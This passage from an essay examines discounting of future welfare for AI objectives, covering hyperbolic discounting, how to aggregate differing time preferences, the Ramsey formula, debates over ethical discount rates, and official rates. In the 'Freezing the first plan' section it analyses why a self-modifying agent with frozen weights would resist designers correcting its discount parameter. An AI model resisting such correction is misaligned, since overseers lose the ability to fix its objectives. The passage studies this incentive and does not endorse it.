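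A predictor anticipates this. Waiting n years saves it 5 units but loses it n, so it won't accept a wait of more than five years. *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) credits Strotz with this approach, in which the agent looks for a strategy that none of its later selves would want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such strategy exists under fairly general conditions. But there can be several with different results, which they consider another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

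### Freezing the first plan

*Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) states that, without some means of commitment, there is "no reason to expect" a later decision-maker to follow the original plan. People commit themselves with contracts and locked savings accounts. An AI system that can change its own software could instead replace its discounting rule with the weights that the rule assigns, in year 0, to each date. Unlike locking the fund, this would let it respond to news, such as an epidemic in year 8. By Lattimore and Hutter's condition, its plans would hold from then on.

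Freezing the weights makes the agent much more patient as it ages. In year 100, an agent that applies 1/(1 + t) afresh gives people in year 200 about 1% of the weight it gives people alive in year 100. An agent with frozen weights gives them about 50%, because it still uses 1/101 for year 100 and 1/201 for year 200. But freezing doesn't reduce the agent's extreme impatience about the first few years, which it acts on right away.

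The frozen weights would also preserve any mistake in the original rule. If the designers decide in year 20 that k should have been 0.01 rather than 1, the agent has a reason to resist the correction, because the change would lead to choices that are worse by its current weights. An exponential discounter has no motive to rewrite its own weights, since its discounting is time-consistent, but it has the same reason to resist other people changing γ.

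This argument applies only to a system that predicts its own later choices and can influence them. A re-planner has no reason to bind itself, because it expects to follow its current plan anyway. A system might therefore reverse its plans harmlessly for years and start protecting them only once it can predict the reversals.

### Generations that disagree about saving

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the same idea to successive generations. Each generation cares about later ones but more about itself, which leads to quasi-hyperbolic weights. As a result, each generation wants the next to save more than the next will choose to.

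Suppose three generations share 100 units of a resource, and each generation's wellbeing is the logarithm of what it uses. Each generation gives its own wellbeing a weight of 1 and the wellbeing of every later generation a weight of 0.5.

| | Generation 1 uses | Generation 2 uses | Generation 3 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Generation 1's plan | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| What happens | 50 | 33 | 17 |

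Generation 1 gives the other two equal weight, so it wants them to share the remaining 50 units equally. But Generation 2 counts its own wellbeing twice as much as Generation 3's and uses two thirds of what it inherits. In this example, Generation 1 saves the same amount even if it predicts this, because with logarithmic wellbeing, splitting the inheritance in fixed proportions only adds a constant to its score, however much it saves.

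If Generation 1 left an AI system in charge of the resource, with orders to carry out its plan, Generation 3 would get 25 units instead of 17. Generation 2 would lose those 8 units and, by its own weights, would be worse off. When a single agent binds itself, it overrules only its own later preferences, but here the plan overrules other people. Generation 1 would also be enforcing a restraint that it didn't practice, since it took 50 units when an equal share was 33. (Disagreements of this kind can arise even if everyone discounts at a constant rate, as long as the rates differ.)

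### How much distant people count

Exponential discounting with γ at 0.99 and hyperbolic discounting with k at 0.01 both reduce the weight of an outcome one year away by about 1%, but the weights they give to outcomes in the distant future are extremely different.

| Delay in years | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.01 |
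| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 0.0001 |

The exponential weights add up to 100, and everything after year 1,000 contributes about 0.004% of that. The hyperbolic weights have no finite sum. The years from 1,000 to 10,000 carry almost as much weight as the first 1,000, and so do the years from 10,000 to 100,000. For a steady population with good lives and no end date, the discounted total is therefore infinite, and the agent again can't compare plans by their totals.

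One remedy is to weight rewards by 1/(1 + kt)ᵖ, with p above 1. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the total is then finite as long as rewards are bounded. But p has to be larger if the population keeps growing. If the population grew forever in proportion to the cube of time, as in the simple model of space settlement, p would have to be above 4.

Hyperbolic weights also change when settlement is most valuable. For an agent with γ at 0.99, the weighted value peaks about 300 years after settlement begins. With hyperbolic weights and k at 0.01, it is proportional to t³/(1 + 0.01t), which keeps rising for as long as the settled volume grows with the cube of time. Such an agent would give enormous weight to people in the distant future in its plans, but if it is a re-planner, it may never do anything for them, just as it never builds the shelter.

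### Reinforcement learning with other discount functions

Hyperbolic discounting is hard to use in reinforcement learning because it violates an assumption of the usual Bellman equation, that the agent values later rewards in the same proportions now as it will at the next step. Fedus and colleagues get around this by learning values for several discount factors at once and combining them. This works because the average of γᵗ, over discount factors γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, is exactly 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic discount.

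They first tested this on a choice between paths, where longer paths had larger rewards and the risk of dying along the way was unknown. The combined values had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single γ they tried. One single γ also picked the right path, so the advantage was in estimating the values of all the paths.

In a second test, their hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned the same set of values and acted on an ordinary exponential discount did about equally well. The gain therefore seems to come from learning about several horizons at once, not from hyperbolic preferences.

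The agent of Fedus and colleagues was a re-planner. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) compared it with a second agent that kept the discount weights it had at the start of each game, much like the frozen plan described above. The second agent scored higher in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median gain of 18%. Part of that advantage came from knowing how much time had passed. When the re-planner also had this information, the second agent still scored higher in 33 games, but the median gain fell to 8%. The second agent also beat an exponential discounter with γ at 0.99 in 40 games, although that discounter couldn't see the time. The scores are averages over only three training runs per game.

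Other experiments are less informative about which discount function is best. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023), in *UGAE*, trained a simulated robot to balance a double pendulum and raised its average score from 3,364 to 8,213. The discounting was non-exponential and did not change, so the gain came from a better method of estimating how good each action was. Ko and Huh avoid the Bellman equation and report more accurate and stable results than existing methods on hyperbolic problems. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent learn which discount factors suit its current task. The agent adapted well in small grid worlds, but in the last of three tasks it settled on unsuitable factors in about half of the runs.

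The practical methods also tend to lose the large weights on the distant future. Moghimi and colleagues switch to exponential discounting after some point in endless tasks. Even without a switch, a mixture of finitely many exponential discounts eventually shrinks at least as fast as its slowest-shrinking one. Their Atari agent used discount factors no higher than 0.999, so its weight on step 10,000 was at most 0.005%, while the hyperbolic formula it was approximating gives 0.2%. If each step were a year, people living 10,000 years from now would count for less than a fortieth of what the formula implies.

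## Combining people and generations who discount differently

People who each discount at a constant rate can still make joint plans they later reverse, if their rates differ. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple who share everything. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and they choose the option with the highest combined score. Ten units of wellbeing today score 10 for each of them, or 20 in total. Fifteen units tomorrow score 7.5 for Constantine and 12 for Patience, or 19.5 in total, so they take the 10 today. But if the choice is between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait, then reverse the plan tomorrow because they face the first choice again.

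An AI system that served this couple by adding up their scores would reverse its plans in the same way. If it did the same for a large group whose discount factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would discount hyperbolically.

### Averaging the discount factors

A designer could instead give the system one average factor, 0.65 for this couple. The system would then keep to its plans, but it might reject a plan that both people prefer. Jackson and Yariv show this with one person who cares only about today (a factor of 0) and another who counts all days equally (a factor of 1). The table gives the scores of three plans for each person and for the average factor of 0.5.

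| Plan (wellbeing on days 1, 2 and 3) | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both people prefer B to A, but a system that uses their average discount factor, 0.5, ranks A higher. Moving from A to B changes the score by 1 − 6γ + 6γ², which is positive when γ is near 0 or 1 but negative in between. For any two different factors, two people with those factors would both favor some similar change that a system with a factor in between would reject. A factor outside their range can also go against what both people prefer, since a system more patient than both would make them wait for things they would rather have now.

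*Decreasing Impatience* (2021) proves that, for choices between single rewards on single dates, the geometric mean of people's discount factors is the only method that respects unanimity, stays time-consistent and meets an independence condition. For Constantine and Patience, this mean is about 0.63. Because it lies between their factors, it can still reject a plan they both prefer when benefits are spread over three or more dates.

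Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third person joins the other two in the table, with a factor of 0.5. Two of the three now prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Jackson and Yariv prove that the difficulty is general. Suppose a group has a smooth utility function that respects unanimity, ranks futures by the same rule at every date and never leads the group to reverse a plan. Then the group must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone whose factor is different.

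### An agent that never gets to work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, an agent serves two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

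| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But an agent that makes a new plan every morning faces the same comparison each time, so it plays every day and gets the worst score of the four.

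Pitis requires each separate objective and the agent's combined preferences to meet the seven axioms from Pitis's 2019 paper. The combined preferences must also respect unanimity among the objectives. By a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, the combined value is then a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

Looking one step ahead, this sum contains w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′, where V₁′ and V₂′ are the values of the next state. If the agent has a single discount factor γ and fixed weights, the same part must equal γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′). The two expressions agree for all possible values only if

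w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

If the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ differ, one of the weights must be zero, and the agent ignores the objective with that weight.

### Weights that shrink at different speeds

The proof assumes that the combined reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis's solution drops this assumption and multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned and never stops. The agent only has to store one extra number for each objective.

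Under this scheme, the most patient person's aims gain weight relative to the others' over time. If an AI system serves two people with yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and starts by weighting them equally, the more patient person has about 8 times as much weight as the other after 50 years and 62 times as much after 100.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing that year, then earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to. The plan with the highest combined score, 14.1, is to wait two years and then expand. Expanding immediately scores 13, and never expanding scores 13.5.

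The agent has to know how many years have passed, because an agent that started over each year would always decide to wait two more. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after a finite number of steps, the best plan follows the preferences of the most patient person and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. They also give an efficient method for computing the plan when the agent knows how its environment works. Learning in an unknown environment is harder. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists differences in people's time preferences among the open problems for systems that serve several people.

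The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a related theorem in the last week of his life, and Milgrom (2024) proved it in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. The theorem concerns policies that depend only on the current state, as ordinary reinforcement learning policies do. If people's discount factors all differ and any state can follow any other, then any such policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another must be one person's favorite. This conclusion doesn't apply to policies that can also depend on the date, but Milgrom reports that Arrow thought the date should be irrelevant to environmental policy.

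### Is it fair to favor the patient?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, prove that shrinking weights of this kind are the only ones that keep a weighted sum of people's scores time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires the group to rank futures by the same rule at every date. Millner and Heal drop that requirement, so the two results don't contradict each other.

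They defend this choice with a story about twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. When they inherit a fortune at 60, a planner divides it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her share than Bertha has of hers. A planner who gave the twins equal weights again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, and a planner who lets the weights shrink would let Bertha keep her savings.

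The story is persuasive because both twins are there from the start and Ada has already benefited from spending early. The argument is much weaker for an AI system that outlives the people it first served. An impatient person born in year 90 would have very little influence on the system, even though someone else enjoyed the early benefits.

Experiments offer only weak evidence that people who decide for a group prefer not to shrink the weights. Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose for others whose "discount factors" set the cash value of colored tokens, with one color for each of three periods. About three quarters of the participants showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices between fixed plans. To find out whether people reverse a plan, an experimenter has to let the first period pass and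 ask them again.

### Uncertainty about the right rate

The same mathematics applies to one decision-maker who doesn't know which discount rate is right. Weitzman (1998) argues in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that such a person should average the discount factors for each date instead of the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. The average rate is 3%, but over long periods the average discount factor falls much more slowly than 3% a year.

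| Years from now | Weight at a constant 3% | Average of the weights at 1% and 5% | Rate at which the average is then falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.0023 | 0.067 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.0000002 | 0.0033 | 1.0% |

After a century or two, the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so only the 1% case matters. In general, the discount rate implied by the average falls over time toward the lowest rate that has any chance of being right. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) points out that the same pattern appears in a finite group of people who discount at different constant rates, where the most patient member sets the group's rate in the long run.

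Weitzman's rates are returns on capital, so his argument is about discounting money, and economists have disputed it even there. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that comparing projects by their expected value at a distant future date, instead of today, makes the rate rise toward the highest possible one. Gollier and Weitzman later concluded from a joint model that the rate should fall.

Uncertainty also differs from disagreement in that evidence may eventually resolve it. A system that learns which return on capital is right has a good reason to change its plans. But evidence can't settle whose impatience an AI system should adopt when Alice and Bob simply want different things.

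### How the first generation decides for everyone

Time consistency has a drawback when the people being served change. If the plan that is best by the first generation's weights must still be best a century later, the people alive then can respond to new facts but have no say in how the objectives are weighed.

A designer could give every generation its own weight from the start. If there are infinitely many generations and each one's utility lies between 0 and 1, the weighted total is guaranteed to be finite only if the weights have a finite sum. For example, if each generation gets half the weight of the one before, all generations after the tenth together get only about 0.1% of the total weight.

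Pitis shows that some finite group of early generations therefore always decides, though the group is larger when the choice is closer. This resembles Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present, though here it is later generations' preferences that don't matter.

Methods that use only people's rankings can be even more one-sided. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2010) starts from a 1978 result by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page. They showed that if a method meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem on voting, and removing an identical first period from two futures never changes how it ranks them, then the first generation is a dictator. Edward Packel proved in 1980 that no method meets all of these conditions.

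Bossert and Suzumura think the requirement is too strong, because it still counts the first generation's preferences after its period is over. They propose removing those preferences along with the period. If each generation cares only about its own period, the result is a chronological dictatorship, in which the first generation decides, the second decides only if the first is indifferent, and so on. A tiny gain for the first generation then outweighs a catastrophe for all the others. An AI system that adds up utilities avoids this result because it uses information about how much people gain or lose, which Arrow's conditions exclude.

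### Letting old preferences fade

Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the preferences of past generations gradually lose influence. Suppose each day in the play-and-work example brings a new generation that gives both objectives a weight of 1. After each day, a generation's two weights are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.9, as before, and both are also multiplied by a further factor η, which is less than 1. The agent adds up each objective's weights across all generations so far and acts on the totals.

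| Influence kept per day (η) | Days of play before work starts | Score by the first day's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first generation counts | 1 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.06 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.91 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 2/3 or less | Work never starts | 1.00 |

The agent postpones the work for only a few days if old preferences fade slowly, but if they fade quickly it behaves like the agent that makes a new plan every morning. The scores in the last column use the first generation's weights, and historical discounting is supposed to reduce that generation's control, so a lower score isn't necessarily a failure. But if work stands for something like storing nuclear waste safely, giving each generation more freedom could leave all the later ones worse off.

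### People who have no weight of their own

Historical discounting adds new generations only when they arrive, so until then they count only as much as people already alive care about them. As *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* notes, "the future has no vote". Respecting unanimity doesn't protect future generations, because everyone alive today might agree to use up a resource that people will need in 200 years.

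Millner and Heal illustrate this with a country that discovers a huge oil deposit. If its citizens decide together how much to extract, later generations count only to the extent that current citizens care about them. The alternative is for a planner to give everyone who will ever live their own weight. The planner would then ignore current citizens' opinions about how much the future matters, which Millner and Heal say is a lot to ask those citizens to accept.

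*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018) shows that a planner who discounts at a constant rate can respect unanimity among all individuals in all generations without ignoring any of them. But over a long enough period, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual. Jackson and Yariv's theorem doesn't rule this out, because unanimity is much rarer when later generations are included. For example, if everyone alive today wants to consume something now, the people who would have inherited it may object.

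The reason is easiest to see if every generation has the same discount factor γ, so that it gives the next generation's wellbeing a weight of γ, the one after that γ², and so on. The planner wants to give the wellbeing of generation t a total weight of δᵗ, counting the current generation as generation 0. Part of that weight comes from the concern of earlier generations, and the planner has to supply the rest directly:

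Direct weight on generation t = δᵗ − γδᵗ⁻¹ = (δ − γ)δᵗ⁻¹

With γ at 0.5 and δ at 0.8, the direct weights are 1, 0.3, 0.24, 0.19 and so on. The wellbeing of people ten generations from now has a total weight of 0.11, compared with 0.001 if only the current generation's preferences count. If δ equals γ, every direct weight after the first is zero, so an AI system that adopts the discount factor of the people it serves gives future people no direct weight. Any δ between γ and 1 gives every future generation some direct weight, so the current generation's preferences can't determine which value to use.

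## Choosing a discount rate from behaviour or from ethics

The preferences of people alive today can't settle how much direct weight a planner should give to later generations, so the discount rate has to come from somewhere else. Some economists take it from interest rates and from how much people save. Other economists, and most moral philosophers who write on the subject, derive it from ethics. Both groups use the Ramsey formula, which grew out of a 1928 paper on saving by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

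r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, one more dollar does half as much good if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

To see why the formula holds, suppose a planner can give up one dollar of consumption now to provide 1 + r dollars next year. Let δ be 1%, η 1.5 and g 2%. People will be 2% richer next year, so an extra dollar will do less good by a factor of 1.02^1.5, or about 1.030. The planner also divides next year's wellbeing by 1.01 because it comes later. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile only if 1 + r is at least 1.030 × 1.01, or about 1.040. This is a return of about 4%, which matches the formula's 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%.

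The term ηg can also be negative. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year and δ is zero, r is −1.5%, and the planner values a dollar next year more than a dollar now.

### Measuring the rate or deriving it

Supporters of the descriptive position think r should be measured. One reason is opportunity cost. A planner who chooses a low-return project for the sake of future people leaves them poorer than a higher-return investment would have, provided that someone would actually have kept the money invested for them.

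Their other reason is respect for what people want. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (Beard and Kaczmarek) explains that a society's long-term interest rate depends on the marginal saver, the person who is indifferent between saving and borrowing. A government that ignores this person's impatience replaces its citizens' preferences with its own moral opinions. *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden, 2024) associates this approach with the economist William Nordhaus and describes its underlying idea as being concerned for future generations because people today care about them.

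On the prescriptive position, future people matter whether or not anyone alive cares about them. Its supporters accept discounting for rising incomes but treat the choice of δ as a moral question, and usually set δ at or near zero. The Stern Review, the best-known example, set δ at 0.1% only to account for the risk of extinction.

The choice greatly affects the present value of future damage. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Stern Review's central discount rate was 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-term rate was 4.5%. A million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

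### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. (Beard and Kaczmarek point out that he may not have believed this. Elsewhere he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that the distant cooling of the world had almost no present value.)

Nordhaus suggested that Stern's impartiality was a peculiarity of British utilitarianism. But Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, notes that John Rawls and Simon Caney, who both reject utilitarianism, also reject pure time preference. Caney argues that a person's date of birth doesn't make their needs less pressing or give them a lower moral status.

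In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit examines six arguments for discounting. Most appeal to something that matters, such as risk, wealth or kinship, but is only roughly related to time. Parfit concludes that planners should account for those things directly.

One of Parfit's examples is a policy that might cause genetic deformities. Suppose $100,000 would compensate an affected child and money earns 5% a year. The government would have to set aside about $95,000 now for a case next year, but only about $38,000 for a case in 20 years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate, but it is just as bad. If nobody intends to pay the compensation, the lower cost is no reason to worry less about the later deformity.

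Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen similarly argued in 1992 that planners should discount outcomes for being unlikely, not for being late. Mintz-Woo, in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019), replies that this is a false choice, since the chance that a policy will make no difference usually grows with time. A small positive δ can represent that chance when the planner's model leaves it out. This defends a positive δ as a shortcut, but gives no reason to care less about later people who will certainly exist.

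### How much a zero rate can demand

A common objection to setting δ to zero is that it would require people alive now to save too much. Suppose all income comes from capital that always earns 5%, and the population is constant. For consumption to grow at a rate g, capital must also grow at g, so people must save a share g/5% of their income. The Ramsey formula gives the best growth rate, (5% − δ)/η. The table shows the share of income that people should save to achieve it.

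| Pure time preference | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 49% |
| 1.5% | 70% | 35% |

With δ at zero and η at 1, people should save everything, like the miser in Beard and Kaczmarek's paper who grows very rich while living in poverty. The figures would be less extreme if returns fell as capital accumulated. The table also shows that doubling η, which gives more weight to the poorer, earlier generations, cuts saving by more than raising δ to 1.5% does.

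A higher η doesn't reduce the sacrifices asked of people today when those sacrifices are justified by the number of future people rather than by economic growth. Mintz-Woo points out that even trivial benefits to a vast future population could outweigh large losses today. Discounting for risk may not reduce the sacrifices much either. At a rate of 0.1% a year and with a constant population, all future years together still count as much as 1,000 present years.

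Parfit answers that people who make this objection really believe that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, not that future benefits matter less, and that a discount rate is a poor way to express this belief. Suppose a government can prevent either 1,000 deaths ten years from now or a million deaths 300 years from now, at the same cost. Neither choice demands a greater sacrifice, but a 3% discount rate counts the 1,000 earlier deaths as 744 and the million later ones as only 141.

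### Kinship and fairness

Mogensen defends a positive δ by appealing to relationships. People may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking strangers have lower moral status, so Caney's argument doesn't rule out caring more about nearer generations. The next generation are our children, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. If concern halved with each 30-year generation, δ would be about 2.3% a year.

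This reasoning gives a single person no ground for discounting the wellbeing of unrelated people. Mogensen responds by applying it to humanity as a whole. All future people will be descendants of people now alive, so humanity, when it makes a collective decision about the global climate, can favor its children over its more distant descendants.

Parfit raised two objections to discounting for kinship. First, the discount should level off, because it is hard to see why the sixth generation should matter less to us than the fifth. Second, it shouldn't apply to severe harms. Mogensen answers the second objection with a case in which someone could divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. The reasons against diverting it seem much stronger if the one person is your own child, so relationships seem to matter even when lives are at stake.

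The objection that concern levels off is more damaging to a constant rate. If concern stops falling after five generations, the kinship argument supports a δ of about 2% for roughly 150 years and zero after that. People living in 10,000 years would then count for about 3% as much as we do (a weight of one, halved five times), whereas a constant 2.3% would give them practically no weight.

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the effects of time on people justify caring less about later wellbeing. Time separates people, makes later people's existence depend on earlier events, and lets us help only those who come after us. It also allows growth, so later people will probably be richer. Parfit had objected that some future people will be poor, and that their contemporaries' wealth does not justify discounting their wellbeing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should be the ones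 to help. They think today's billionaires should do more about today's poverty, but that it may be unfair to make them pay to reduce future poverty as well, when far richer people could do so.

They would put this concern for equality into δ rather than η, because they consider η a measurable fact about how much people gain from consumption. But this reason for discounting would disappear if growth stopped, while a δ written into a program would stay the same. Beard and Kaczmarek also think that a preference for present wellbeing probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk. That can be true only if δ is small or the risks are near, since at 1% a year people who live more than 1,000 years from now count for almost nothing.

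### What experts recommend

Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a discount rate for climate policy and reported their answers in 2001. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. Drupp and colleagues later surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting, and asked about each part of the Ramsey formula separately. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues then put the same questions to philosophers and reported the results in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*.

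| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who responded | 197 | 29 |
| Number who gave any figures | 185 | 15 |
| Median discount rate (r) | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Median pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share who chose a δ of zero | 25% | 64% |
| Average weight on ethics rather than market returns | 61.5% | 78.5% |

A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because nearly half of the philosophers gave no figures and some questions received only ten answers. The published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), acknowledges that the agreement hides important differences over ethics.

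Few respondents in either group (about a fifth) recommended a rate equal to their own δ + ηg. Half of the philosophers recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27% of the economists, even though the philosophers said they put more weight on ethics.

### Official rates

Britain has recently changed its discount rate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the government's guide to judging public projects, based the rate on opportunity cost until 2003, then switched to a version of the Ramsey formula. It set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, and added 1% for the risk of catastrophe, which gave 3.5%. The rate fell to 3% for effects more than 30 years away and 2.5% for those more than 75 years away.

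*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended a rate of 3% for the first 30 years. It left δ at 0.5%, lowered g to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for the possibility of economic disasters. That gives 1.875%, which Freeman and Groom rounded up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a new survey and other countries' rates. They then added 1% for the risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy.

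Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported on September 4 that the Treasury would lower its discount rate, and the Treasury updated the Green Book on October 28. The headline rate is now 3%, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full (University of York, 2026). At the new rate, a benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth about £412,000 today, up from £356,000 at the old rate.

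The United States has relied more on market returns. Under federal guidance from 2003, agencies were to use both 3%, based on government bonds, and 7%, based on returns to private capital. A revision in November 2023 lowered the main rate to 2%, but an executive order in January 2025 directed the budget office to bring back the 2003 guidance.

### Writing a rate into an AI's objective

A designer might reasonably want to avoid the moral dispute by giving an AI system the official rate or the market rate. The most likely mistake in doing so is to apply a rate for money to an objective that measures wellbeing. Only 0.5 percentage points of Britain's 3% rate are pure time preference. A person's wellbeing in 100 years has a weight of 0.05 at 3% and 0.61 at 0.5%. The old Green Book partly allowed for this by discounting health at only 1.5%, on the grounds that the adjustment for rising incomes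 doesn't apply to health.

Market rates also come from trades between living people. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) observe in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that future people can't defend their interests in markets or politics. The British bond yields in Freeman and Groom's review extend only 40 years ahead, so they include no price for a benefit in 2200.

Eden shows why living people's preferences may not settle how much weight future people should get, even though parents love their children. Suppose a planner counts three generations equally, and each generation gives its children half the weight it gives itself. The middle and youngest generations each get a weight of 1.5, with 1 from their own preferences and 0.5 from their parents', so parental love gives the youngest no advantage over the middle one. Eden proves a general version of this for steady population growth, provided the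 planner gives later generations enough weight and keeps counting the preferences of people who have died. The generations' relative weights still depend on the planner's own rate of time preference, and parental love doesn't determine what that rate should be.

An interest rate is also a price for small changes. Suppose consumption per person will double from 100 to 200 over 35 years, with δ at zero and η at 1. An extra unit of consumption then is worth half a unit now. If a disaster would instead cut consumption to 10, multiplying the lost 190 units by one half gives a loss of 95. But the actual loss of wellbeing is equivalent to about 300 present units, because each further unit lost hurts more than the one before. (With η at 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, and ln(200/10) is about 3.)

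Interest rates tell us even less about how to make choices that affect whether people will exist at all. Those choices depend on a population axiology, a theory of how to rank outcomes in which different people exist, and people can trade bonds without having one. Freeman and Groom recommend a separate analysis of wellbeing for the largest projects and for effects more than 125 years away, so an AI system that applied the official rate to human extinction would be using it well outside the range that the rate's own experts recommend.

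Finally, a powerful AI could change the rate it was supposed to copy. Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.5, the Ramsey formula raises the discount rate r from 3.5% to 15.5%. That makes sense for money, because people would be 117 times richer after 50 years. But if the system applied the new rate to lives, a death in 50 years would count about 1/240 as much as it did under the old rate, only because the economy was growing faster.

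The system's own investments could instead lower the rate. If it invested so much that capital became abundant, returns would fall, and the lower discount rate would then justify still more investment. An ordinary investor is too small for this to matter. But if the AI became the marginal saver, it would be copying a rate that its own decisions had set, and that rate would no longer reflect anyone's preferences. A designer could avoid this by fixing the rate at its value on some date, but the rate would then stay the same even if people's preferences changed.

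### The case for following people's preferences anyway

These problems don't make it safe to give an AI a δ of zero and let it act. In the saving example, such a system could take half or more of people's income to benefit their descendants. Voters can remove a government that does this, but they might not be able to stop a powerful AI. The designers could also be wrong about δ. The experts who have studied δ the most disagree about its value, and a small group of programmers has no special authority to settle it for everyone else.

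People's preferences also include more than impatience. Citizens vote for climate laws and nature reserves that they wouldn't pay for as individual investors, partly because each person's contribution would achieve so little. An AI guided by a broad measure of what people want would take those votes into account, while one guided by bond yields would miss most of them.

I think the strongest part of this case is about power rather than time, and it supports a limit on sacrifice more than it supports a high δ.

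An AI could use a δ near zero to compare plans, but choose only among plans that require living people to give up no more than they have accepted. It would then prevent the million later deaths in Parfit's example rather than the 1,000 earlier ones, because both plans require the same sacrifice, but it still couldn't impose a saving rate of 98%. The designer would need to know how much people are willing to give up for later generations, which interest rates don't measure.

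## Learning time preferences from human behaviour

Interest rates are a poor guide to how people weigh the future, but an AI system could also try to learn this from their behavior. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

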